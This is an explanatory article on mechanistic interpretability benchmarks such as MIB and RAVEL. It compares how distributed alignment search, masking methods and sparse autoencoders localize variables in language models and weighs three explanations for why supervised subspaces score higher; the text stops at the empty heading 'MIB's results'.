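# Human-specified variables and a model's own variables in interpretability localization benchmarks

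## What a localization benchmark measures

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular behavior and try to work out what those parts compute. A localization benchmark tests the tools they use. Researchers choose a variable they suspect a language model uses, such as the country a city is in, and measure how well each tool finds where the model represents that variable.

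One such test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains on the chosen variable, scored best. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large set of features from a model's internal activity without labels, did no better than raw neurons. This result needs explaining because SAEs are meant to improve on neurons. A single neuron tends to encode many concepts at once, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains, and an SAE should separate them.

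Supervised subspace methods like DAS score higher than SAE features, and this gap could have several causes. The dictionaries, which are the full sets of features that unsupervised methods learn, may be poor. The test may favor human concepts over the quantities a model actually works with. Or DAS may lead because it is trained on the score, which is roughly why Mueller and colleagues call its lead unsurprising. Evaluating these explanations requires knowing what number the benchmark computes and when each method uses the answer key.

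### The causal model and the network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden vector. In Llama2-7B, a hidden vector has 4,096 numbers. "Neuron" here means one of those numbers.

The other side is the causal model, a small diagram of variables and rules that researchers propose as a summary of how the network does a task. Mueller and colleagues use a short one for questions about cities. It takes in a prompt and extracts the city and the attribute in question. It then looks up three variables for the city (country, continent and language) and outputs whichever one the prompt asks for. These are human-specified variables because someone wrote them down before looking inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where",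 since the hypothesis about the algorithm comes before the search for its location.

The network may not work this way. Mueller and colleagues note in a footnote that a model's concepts may not relate to those a person would use on the same task. The model's native variables, meaning the quantities its later computation uses, may or may not include anything like "continent".

### Interchange interventions

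An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis using two inputs, a base and a counterfactual. The model runs on the base, but with one part of its internal state set to the value it takes on the counterfactual. The experimenter then looks at the output.

One can do this by hand on the causal model. Mueller and colleagues give an addition example with base 17+25 and counterfactual 30+47. The base has a carried one (7+5 is more than 9) and the counterfactual has none. Setting the carry to 0 changes the causal model's output on the base from 42 to 32. The steps are the same on the language model, except that one has to guess which features of which hidden vector represent the carry. One runs the model on the counterfactual, records those features, writes them into the run on the base, and runs the remaining layers. If the model also outputs 32, that is one piece of evidence for the guess.

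Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such trials on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the counterfactual dataset, a fixed set of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a counterfactual $c$. $H$ is the causal model and $X$ the variable under test. $N$ is the network, and $\Pi$ is the set of features that supposedly holds $X$. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies the theory behind IIA, treating it as a measure of how close $H$ comes to being an abstraction of $N$.

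The score covers only the pairs in $D$, so what it measures depends a good deal on how those pairs are written. Mueller and colleagues also discard every pair on which the model gets the base or the counterfactual wrong, so IIA describes only how the models succeed. On the city questions, Llama-3.1 8B answers 66.5% of prompts correctly and Gemma-2 2B 70.5%.

### Why the choice of coordinates matters

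The features in $\Pi$ need not be neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

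The output is "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The obvious causal model has one variable for each input and combines them with "and".

We can test whether neuron $h_1$ holds the first variable by using (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the counterfactual. In the causal model, replacing the base's first variable with the counterfactual's value gives "true". In the network, the base has $h_1 = -0.34$ and $h_2 = 0.94$, and the counterfactual has $h_1 = 0.60$. Replacing the base's $h_1$ with the counterfactual's gives a sum of 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". It looks as if the network has no such variable.

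The first input is spread over both neurons, but rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate exactly equal to that input. If we swap that coordinate and then undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

A map like this rotation is called a featurizer. It turns a hidden vector into another set of coordinates, and the method selects some of these as the feature. The map has an inverse, so the edited vector can be put back into the model. An entry in the causal-variable part of MIB consists of a featurizer and a set of features at some location. Entries can use different kinds of featurizer. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team in a 2025 competition built on MIB made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

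### Paris and Tokyo

The city questions in MIB come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark whose running example shows what a good feature has to do.

Suppose a method selects a feature as the place where the model stores a city's continent. To test this, we run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the feature's value. We then run the model on "Paris is on the continent of", which it would normally complete with "Europe", and replace the feature's value with the one from the Tokyo sentence. If the feature carries the continent, the model should now output "Asia".

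The next step is to make the same swap on a different prompt, "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the feature encodes language as well as continent, and perhaps everything else about the city.

Huang and colleagues turn the two demands into two scores. For an attribute $A$:

- **Cause** is the share of trials in which the prompt asks about $A$ and the output changes to the counterfactual city's value.
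- **Iso** is the share of trials in which the prompt asks about some other attribute and the output stays at the base city's value, averaged over the other attributes.

The final score, Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Iso. Swapping the entire hidden vector at a place where it holds everything about the city replaces Paris with Tokyo, which gives a high Cause score but a very low Iso score. If nothing is swapped, Iso is perfect and Cause is close to 0. Both averages are around one half, so a score near 50% is not evidence that a method has found anything. Mueller and colleagues get the same effect within IIA by having half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under test.

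The top of the scale is less clear than the bottom. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may store two attributes in a way that prevents any feature from scoring perfectly on both Cause and Iso. For example, a country determines its continent, so it would be surprising if the model stored the two completely separately. A score of 70% could therefore come from a mediocre feature or from one close to the best that exists in that model.

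### How DAS builds a feature

DAS starts from $k$ random directions in the space of hidden vectors, all at right angles to one another. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $W$. For a base vector $h_b$ and a counterfactual vector $h_c$, the intervention is

$$h' = (I - W^\top W)\,h_b + W^\top W\,h_c$$

In words: remove the part of the base vector that lies in the $k$-dimensional subspace and insert the corresponding part of the counterfactual vector. The model then runs on from $h'$, and the loss is

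$$L_{\mathrm{DAS}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{h'}(b),\; y\big)$$

where $y$ is the causal model's output under the matching intervention and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on $y$. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ and nothing else. The language model and the causal model stay fixed, as Geiger and colleagues stress, so DAS cannot teach the network a new variable by changing its weights. What it can do is turn the subspace, step by step, toward whatever orientation makes the outputs match.

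In the original method, the researcher sets the subspace size $k$ by hand. Mueller and colleagues use 16 dimensions for the carry and an eighth of the hidden vector for city attributes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this with a learned mask that sets $k$ during training.

The choice of training pairs matters as well. Huang and colleagues first train DAS only on cases where the output should change, which targets Cause and ignores Iso. Their multi-task version adds a second loss for the cases where it should stay the same:

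$$L = L_{\mathrm{Cause}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{A^* \neq A} L_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*)$$

with $m$ the number of other attributes. Mueller and colleagues train DAS to maximize the benchmark's own faithfulness metric on the training split. At that point the training objective and the exam are the same thing on different data.

### How DBM selects one

Desiderata-based masking (DBM) builds no new directions. It takes a set of features as given and learns which of them to swap. Every feature $i$ gets one adjustable number $m_i$, and during training the method blends the two runs:

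$$f' = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\circ f_b + \sigma(m/T)\circ f_c$$

Here $f_b$ and $f_c$ are the features on base and counterfactual, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1. The temperature $T$ falls during training, which pushes each of these values toward 0 or 1. The loss is again the cross-entropy to the causal model's output. Huang and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$ to keep the selection small, but Mueller and colleagues do not. Some papers call the method differential binary masking.

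The "desiderata" come from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023). They looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable $x$ in small arithmetic problems, and they masked whole components of the model, 1,640 in all. For training, they wrote triples of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and the output that a swap should produce. In some triples, the alternate had a different value of $x$, and the output should change to match the alternate. In others, only the operation differed, such as plus instead of minus, and the output should stay the same.

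A mask trained only on "should change" triples changed the answer correctly in 93% of held-out cases, but left it alone in only 11% of the cases where it should have. A mask trained on both kinds of triple scored 84% and 82%. The first mask selected a cluster of components in the late layers, while the second selected attention heads mostly in the middle of the model. Davies and colleagues suspect that the first mask had picked out the components that write out the finished answer instead of the ones they were looking for.

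### How an SAE comes by its features

An SAE trains on hidden vectors alone. An encoder maps each vector $h$ to a much longer vector $z$ in which few entries are active, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ from it. In the common form that Peng and colleagues set out, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \lVert \hat h - h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes having many active latents. Another variant drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest latents. The loss does not use base and counterfactual pairs, a causal model, or a list of continents.

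Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs, which used 16,384 latents to represent the 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B's hidden vector. The training data was 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Every sentence mentioned an entity from the training set, so the data reflected the researchers' topic, though they didn't use attribute labels to select it. Mueller and colleagues used existing SAEs from two public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope.

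After an SAE is trained, someone still has to choose which of its thousands of latents represent "continent". Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents and keep those with a large enough weight, which selects latents that correlate with the continent. Mueller and colleagues run DBM over the latents, which selects those whose swap changes the model's output. This criterion is much closer to what the benchmark scores. DBM has since been used with other label-free methods too. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), for example, applies it to its own features, "mirroring the way SAEs are evaluated".

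An SAE is also at a disadvantage to a rotation because its reconstruction is never exact, so it has no true inverse. Mueller and colleagues handle this by adding the base input's reconstruction error back in after every swap. Any trace of "Europe" in the part of Paris's vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct therefore remains, whichever latents the mask selects.

### Where the answer key enters

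The human-specified variable can be used when a method builds its features, when it selects among them, or only when the benchmark scores the result. Mueller and colleagues also test principal components, the directions along which a set of hidden vectors varies most.

| Candidate in MIB | What shapes the features | What selects them | Variable first enters at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | Answers from the causal model | No separate step | Building |
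| Neurons with DBM | The network's own coordinates | Mask trained on the causal model's answers | Selecting |
| Principal components with DBM | Variance of the hidden vectors | Mask trained on the causal model's answers | Selecting |
| SAE latents with DBM | Reconstruction and sparsity | Mask trained on the causal model's answers | Selecting |
| Full hidden vector | The network's own coordinates | Nothing, the whole vector goes in | Scoring |

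The word "unsupervised" can be misleading here, because both benchmarks use labels to choose every SAE's latents before scoring it. Huang and colleagues list their SAE's supervision as "None", but they use attribute labels to train the classifier that picks its latents.

For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues try a few token positions at each layer, keep the one with the highest score, and report the best layer's score alongside the average over layers. The variable therefore helps choose the location for every method, even the whole-vector swap in the last row of the table.

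The methods also differ greatly in how much they can learn from the benchmark's labels. With 512 directions in Llama2-7B, one of the sizes that Huang and colleagues tried, DAS adjusts 512 × 4,096 numbers, about two million. A mask over the neurons of the same vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and a mask over their SAE's latents would have 16,384. A mask can also only keep or drop existing neurons or latents. If one latent encodes both continent and language, DBM has to select both or neither, while DAS can search for another direction that might separate them.

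## Three explanations of the gap and what each predicts

Searching for new directions helps DAS only if the model has variables of its own to find, so comparing the explanations of the gap requires defining those variables.

### Decodable, structured and used

A native variable is a quantity that the model's later computation uses, whether or not people have a word for it. The set of all native variables is the model's native ontology. Native variables are easy to confuse with decodable information, which is anything a classifier can predict from a hidden vector, and with structure in the activations, which is any regular pattern in the hidden vectors, such as a cluster or a curve.

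An example from *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, shows how the three explanations differ. A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read color and shape independently. Let the hidden vector be $h = (c, s)$, where $c$ is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and $s$ is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle.

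"Blue square" is decodable because a classifier only has to check whether $c + s > 1$. It also appears in the structure of the hidden vectors, which form four clusters, one of them containing the blue squares. But the native variables are $c$ and $s$, and no later layer detects blue squares.

The post argues that an SAE with four latents would learn the four kinds of object, since then only one latent is active at a time instead of two. Now suppose a benchmark tests color, with a blue square as the base and a red circle as the counterfactual. The swap should produce a red square, which is (−1, 1). DAS can do this by swapping the first coordinate. DBM has to choose among the four latents, and only two of them differ between the inputs:

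| Latents swapped | Resulting vector | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1) | Blue square |
| "Blue square" only | (0, 0) | None of the four |
| "Red circle" only | (0, 0) | None of the four |
| Both | (−1, −1) | Red circle |

No choice gives a red square, even though this SAE rebuilds every vector perfectly and each latent has a clear meaning.

Activations can also have structure that the model doesn't use. In another of the post's examples, a model computes a function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$. All the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the inputs as unrelated. A researcher who studies the activations will find the curve and may mistake it for structure the model uses.

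The opposite also happens when ten neurons together approximate $x^2$ and the next layer uses only the one combination of them that gives the answer. The activations alone don't distinguish this direction from the nine others at right angles to it, so one has to look at the next layer's weights to find it.

A layer that reads $c$ and $s$ separately also responds when $c+s$ changes, so a response alone doesn't make a quantity native. The Apollo post proposes choosing the features that make the whole model's causal graph simplest, with the fewest connections. By that standard, $c$ and $s$ are more native than $c+s$, because each feeds its own part of the later computation. The standard makes nativeness a matter of degree, and a model could have good descriptions at more than one level of detail.

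### The model that draws giraffes

A thought experiment from an online forum applies the distinction to a larger model. Someone types "draw me a giraffe" and the model draws one. Its first thirty layers compute fifty numbers that describe the animal to draw, such as its furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers.

"Giraffe" can be decoded from the drawing layers because giraffes form a cluster there and few other animals have the same combination of values. But these layers use only furriness, tail length and so on, so "giraffe" is not one of their native variables. It may well be native to the earlier layers, which have to turn the word into fifty values. Anyone who calls a variable native therefore has to specify where in the model it is native.

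The test in this thought experiment is to set the fifty numbers by hand to values that suit a unicorn. The model then draws a unicorn, even if the training data had no unicorns and the first thirty layers can't produce those values. Unlike a list of known animals, a description in terms of furriness and tail length predicts this result.

The guess in the forum was that an SAE trained on the drawing layers would learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and for "fat giraffe" with a larger dictionary. The SAE's loss penalizes frequent activation, and a latent for size would be active for nearly every animal, while a latent for giraffes would be active only for giraffes. Nobody in the discussion trained such an SAE, so the guess rests only on this argument about the loss.

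A good reply is that a language model does many tasks, only a few of which are involved in any one text, and all of them have to share one dictionary. Suppose the SAE can describe animals either with 50 latents that fire together or with 1,000 latents, one per animal. A dictionary of 16,384 latents, the size that Huang and colleagues used, would fit about 16 tasks at 1,000 latents each, or about 327 at 50 each. The limited dictionary size therefore pushes the SAE toward the model's own variables, but the sparsity penalty has the opposite effect, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

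In the giraffe story, the SAE learns everyday concepts, while the model works with variables that nobody would have listed in advance. A benchmark that tested which animal the model is drawing would give this SAE a high score, since swapping its animal latents turns a giraffe into an elephant. A benchmark that tested furriness would give it a low score, for the same reason that the four-latent SAE could not produce a red square. The SAE would therefore do well on the human concept and badly on the model's own variable. The benchmark-bias explanation requires the reverse, so the story does not defend SAEs against benchmarks.

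### Dictionary failure

This explanation assumes that the model contains the variable, that a good dictionary would represent it in a few latents, and that the tested SAEs do not.

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to doubt the first premise. He doubts that a model's whole computation breaks down into "atoms", linear directions that each have a specific function in the model. A chess program may prefer a move because a deep search favored it, and then no part of the program may represent the reason. A network may also move knights correctly through many small circuits, with no single state that represents the rule. If a language model handled continents in this way, no dictionary could contain "continent", so its absence from an SAE would not be a defect.

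Smith does accept that models represent many simple features of the input as directions, and a city's country is among the simplest such features. A high DAS score is also some evidence that the country variable has a location in the model, as long as DAS has not overfitted. His doubt matters more for variables like goals or deception, because a system can behave as if it had a goal without representing one anywhere.

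The second premise needs some loosening, because "a few latents" is too strict for a variable like country. It has nearly 200 values, and an SAE might give each its own latent. Latents can also divide up concepts in awkward ways. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of hidden vectors $C$ and a latent as the set $\theta$ of vectors on which it is active. This lets them define two familiar problems exactly:

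- Feature splitting: a broad latent gives way to several narrow ones in a larger SAE, so that $\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$ with almost no overlap.
- Feature absorption: a narrow concept lies inside a broad one, $C_{\text{narrow}} \subset C_{\text{broad}}$, but the latent for the broad concept stays off for some of the narrow concept's examples.

Sparsity encourages both. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) gives the example of a latent for Persian cats where one might want a latent for cats.

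Splitting should do little harm on a benchmark like MIB, where the mask can select all the pieces without a penalty. Absorption is worse. Suppose the "Europe" latent stays off for Paris because a "Paris" latent already carries that information. The "Paris" latent probably carries the language as well. Swapping it would then change the language along with the continent, but leaving it alone would leave the continent unchanged.

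Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, questions whether a bad score implies a bad dictionary. He was responding to sparse probing experiments in which a team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent from a small set of SAE latents. Ordinary classifiers trained on the full hidden vector generalized better to unfamiliar data. Marks expects that even with an SAE that perfectly decomposed the activations, the sparse classifiers might not do better than the ordinary ones. He thinks the experiments test whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on a few reasonable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

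One of the experimenters replied that slightly worse performance would have been fine, but that a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". This reply is consistent with both dictionary failure and benchmark bias.

Marks's argument applies less strongly to localization benchmarks, because a classifier can use any direction that correlates with the label, while a swap has to change what the model does. If a dictionary had separate latents for each country and the later layers read those latents, swapping them would change the country, and DAS could do little better. So for a native variable, an ideal dictionary should come close to DAS even if it would not do best at probing.

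The remaining premise is that a variable's absence from the SAE counts against the SAE. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists several reasons why a dictionary might lack a latent for an expected concept. The SAE's training data may have been too narrow, the dictionary may have been too small, or the model may not use that concept to represent the subject. The first two are failures of the dictionary, but if the model doesn't use the concept, a missing latent is the correct result. Researchers can't tell which explanation a missing latent supports without varying the training data and the dictionary size.

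This is expensive. Christopher Potts raises the same problem in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), the notes to his rap song about interpretability methods. He says that when a concept is missing from an SAE, the only way to learn whether it is also missing from the model is to change something and train again. He estimates that reproducing the GemmaScope SAEs would cost over $200,000 in training compute alone.

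Potts also points out that the training objective does not determine a unique dictionary. A latent with activation 4 adds $4\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. Two latents that share its direction, each with activation 2, reconstruct the same vector and also add $4\lambda$. Two SAEs can therefore have equally good losses but different features, so a result for one dictionary may not hold for another. If the variable's representation is nonlinear, more training of the same kind may not help, because SAEs assume that features add linearly, as *Diverse Dictionary Learning* notes when arguing for its own alternative.

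### Benchmark bias

Another possible explanation is that the dictionary has found the variables the model computes with, but the score cannot reflect this because those variables are not the ones in the benchmark.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for the first of these claims in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two sets that only partly overlap, and they expect a closer look to reveal differences even where the sets seem to overlap. For example, researchers named one neuron the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would rename it as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs systematically from sentiment. They worry about confirmation bias, since people hope to find human-like concepts in networks.

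Their clearest examples come from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised top players, and the idea behind it is still unclear. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn a concept even if it is foreign to them.

Hewitt and colleagues say they assume that humans and machines have different concepts. They consider the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they improve, and answer that superhuman systems should move further away from them. Their answer is more convincing for chess than for which continent a city is in. A model that learned from human text has to answer "Europe" for Paris and "Asia" for Tokyo, so something in it must distinguish the two continents. But it may not store the continent separately from everything else about the city.

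Benchmark variables don't have to be everyday concepts either. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues test a variable for the correct answer's position in the list, separately from its letter. The position variable is a guess about the steps of an algorithm, which can be wrong but isn't limited to the words people use for the question's subject.

How large an effect could a slight mismatch have? A commenter on the probing experiments imagined that the SAE had learned "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. The commenter thought that interpretability should care about the "schmarmful" features, since those would be the ones the model uses. With yes-or-no labels split evenly, a correlation of 0.98 means that the two concepts disagree on about 1% of cases:

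$$r = 1 - 2e \;\Rightarrow\; e = \frac{1 - 0.98}{2} = 0.01$$

Here $r$ is the correlation and $e$ is the share of disagreements, assuming they are equally common in both directions. A mismatch this small would lower the score by about one point on an ordinary test set. It could lower the score much more on a test set that concentrates on cases where the two concepts disagree, as unfamiliar data might. To explain a large gap on ordinary pairs, the mismatch would therefore have to be much larger than a correlation of 0.98 implies.

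The claim that the dictionary has found the model's variables is harder to defend. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains the appeal of dictionary learning, which doesn't require researchers to say in advance which properties to look for, as supervised probing does. This is an advantage for discovering unknown concepts. But sparsity is also an assumption about what the variables look like, and the giraffe story and the color example show how it could lead an SAE to the wrong ones. Potts adds that people adjust an SAE's setup until it produces the features they expected, which he considers an informal kind of supervision. Anyone who blames the benchmark has to show separately that the latents are closer to the model's variables than the benchmark's variables are.

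The score can't credit other variables, partly by design, because it only checks the model against the researchers' causal model. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which involves splitting a network into parts and then studying what each part does, from concept-based work, which involves starting with a concept and looking for the parts that carry it. SAEs suit reverse engineering, but localization benchmarks are used to evaluate them on concept-based work.

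DBM can select many latents at once. If country were a combination of six native variables, each with its own latent, a mask that selected all six could still swap the country. A mismatch in concepts therefore doesn't automatically lower the score, but it does when the native variables mix country with other information, so that no group of latents contains the country and nothing else.

The main weakness of benchmark bias as an explanation of the gap is that, on its own, it mostly predicts low scores for every method, including DAS. If the model mixes country with language in everything it computes, DAS's rotation of the coordinates may not separate them. Explaining DAS's high scores requires one of two further assumptions. The first is that the human variable lies along a diagonal, such as $c+s$ in the color example, which DAS can select and a mask over $c$ and $s$ can't. The second is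 that DAS can score high on variables the model doesn't have.

### Training on the score

The remaining explanation is that DAS would beat any SAE, because it trains on the metric that the benchmark reports and has far more freedom than a mask. If so, the gap is weak evidence about dictionaries or concepts.

The commenter who came up with "schmarmful intent" made the same complaint about probing. If researchers start with a well-defined human concept and clean labeled data, fitting a direction to the labels is close to the best method they could use. An SAE is at a disadvantage in this setting because its latents are roughly linear functions of the hidden vector, so a classifier on a few of them can do little that a classifier on the vector can't.

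Training on the score can't account for the whole difference between DAS and DBM, because both do it. DAS can also build directions, and how much this helps depends on the dictionary. If the variable is native and the latents match it, a mask gets close to the highest possible score and DAS can add very little. The advantage grows when the latents are poor, or when the variable isn't native and DAS can find another way to produce the right outputs. The claim that DAS would outscore any dictionary by a wide margin therefore holds only if DAS can score well without finding a native variable.

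The advantage of DAS also does not explain MIB's other result, that SAE latents did no better than neurons. Dictionary failure explains it directly, and benchmark bias can too if neither the neurons nor the latents align with the human variable. However, the SAE's reconstruction error puts it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison.

A practical objection remains even if DAS leads only because it is trained on the score. The experimenter who replied to Marks argued that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if simple classifiers work for this and SAEs don't. That is a reasonable way to choose a tool, but it isn't evidence about which variables the model uses.

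### Predictions

All three explanations could be partly right, and for different variables. Researchers can still tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each would predict if it were the main cause of the gap.

| Evidence | Dictionary failure | Benchmark bias | Training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents against neurons, with the same mask training | Current SAEs show little gain, and better ones would beat neurons | Little gain from any SAE on human-specified variables | No prediction, since both have the same training |
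| Size of the gap across variables | Largest where the SAE's data or size was inadequate | Largest where the human variable cuts across native ones | Present for most variables, and larger when DAS has more directions |
| A better dictionary with the same scoring rule | Gap shrinks | Gap stays about the same | Gap stays about the same |
| A scoring rule without a human-specified variable | SAEs still do badly | SAEs do much better | DAS loses much of its lead |
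| A model whose working variables researchers already know | SAE latents miss those variables | SAE latents match those variables, which differ from the obvious human ones | DAS leads even when the latents match |
| DAS trained on a variable that the model doesn't use | Low score | High score, if bias is to explain the lead of DAS | High score |

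## Benchmark results and where the gap arises

### RAVEL on Llama2-7B

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) reports scores for seven methods on Llama2-7B. Besides cities, it covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. The entity split tests methods on new entities but reuses the prompt templates from training, while the context split tests them on familiar entities in new templates. The table shows Disentangle scores averaged over the five entity types.

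| Method | How it arrives at a feature | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden vector | Swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Classifier picks components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | Classifier picks latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Builds a subspace from attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM on neurons | Trains a mask on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
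| Multi-task DBM on neurons | Same, with a loss for side effects | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Trains a subspace on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Same, with a loss for side effects | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS beat the SAE by 11.5 points on new entities and by 18.8 on new templates. A method that swapped nothing would score about 50, so the SAE's 48.6 is no better than not intervening. DBM on neurons did only slightly better.

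The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. Like DAS, it uses labels to build its feature, but it isn't trained on how a swap changes the model's output. On new entities it scored 48.8, almost the same as the SAE, and every method trained on swaps scored higher. Attribute labels alone were therefore not enough to produce the gap on that split.

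The average also hides two different ways in which the SAE failed. These are the city scores on the entity split:

| Attribute | SAE Cause | SAE Iso | Multi-task DAS Cause | Multi-task DAS Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
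| Timezone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

For five of the six attributes, swapping the SAE's latents had little effect on the other attributes but also rarely changed the attribute under test. Swapping the language latents, for example, changed the language in only 5% of trials. For country, swapping the latents changed the answer slightly more often than multi-task DAS did, but it also disturbed the other attributes in about 60% of trials.

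Tuning may have contributed to this pattern. Huang and colleagues tried several strengths of the classifier's sparsity penalty and kept the one that scored best on development data. If no group of latents separates language from everything else, the best available choice is to swap almost nothing. The same scores could also come from a dictionary with good language latents if the classifier picked others that merely correlate with language, so RAVEL's scores don't distinguish a bad dictionary from a bad selection of latents.

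The gap on new entities also differs a lot between types. It is 20.6 points for cities, 14.9 for occupations, 12.6 for Nobel laureates, 8.2 for objects and only 1.4 for verbs. Every verb has its own past tense, and a linear classifier trained on some verbs predicted none of the past tenses of the others. Multi-task DAS changed the past tense of new verbs in 1.2% of trials. When the verbs were familiar and only the templates were new, the gap was 9 points.

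So DAS needs training labels that carry over to the test cases, as expected if its lead comes from those labels. But the model may also have no general variable for past tense, in which case no method could find one.

### One mask for every feature space

A fairer test trains the same kind of mask on every set of features. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) did this for country and continent in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five solved examples in each prompt and kept only single-token cities that the model answered correctly for. This left 40 cities, combined into 1,600 swaps for each attribute.

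The tests covered four public SAEs. OpenAI's SAE keeps only the $K$ most active latents, while Joseph Bloom's was trained with the standard loss. Apollo Research trained the other two "end to end", with an added penalty when the reconstruction changes the model's output. For one of these, marked "downstream" below, the loss also penalizes changes to the hidden vectors in later layers.

The scores below are for swaps that should change the country and keep the continent. "Knowledge kept" is the model's accuracy on the city prompts when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction without any swaps.

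| Features | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 95 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 56 | 77 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 54 | 44 | 67 | 83 |
| Apollo SAE, downstream | 59 | 44 | 1 | 84 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only OpenAI's SAE could compete with neurons, and that no SAE came close to DAS. At layer 1, the four SAEs scored between 43 and 73 with the same model, data and selection method, so a low score for one SAE is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

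The tie between neurons and the OpenAI SAE may mean less than it seems. At layer 1, the neuron mask for country swapped 89% of the neurons, and the mask for continent swapped 12%. With either mask, country answers were right at least 96% of the time and continent answers less than half the time.

If just under half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping everything would always change the country correctly and would keep the continent in nearly half of the trials, for a score a little above 70. Swapping nothing would get a similar score when continent is the target. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern, with about 95% on country and 50% on continent. Quite possibly, neither set of features separated the two attributes at all.

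DAS did separate them, scoring over 90% on both. But Chaudhary and Geiger split the swaps at random rather than by city, so the training data probably covered nearly every city in the test. This overlap helps the SAE masks too, as the researchers intended, but it means the DAS scores don't show whether the subspace works for cities outside the training data.

Knowledge lost in reconstruction explains some of the low scores. At layer 1, Bloom's SAE kept much less of the model's knowledge than at layer 5 and scored 21 points lower. But the downstream Apollo SAE kept almost none of that knowledge at layer 1 and still scored 59, so reconstruction quality doesn't fully predict the score.

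### MIB's results

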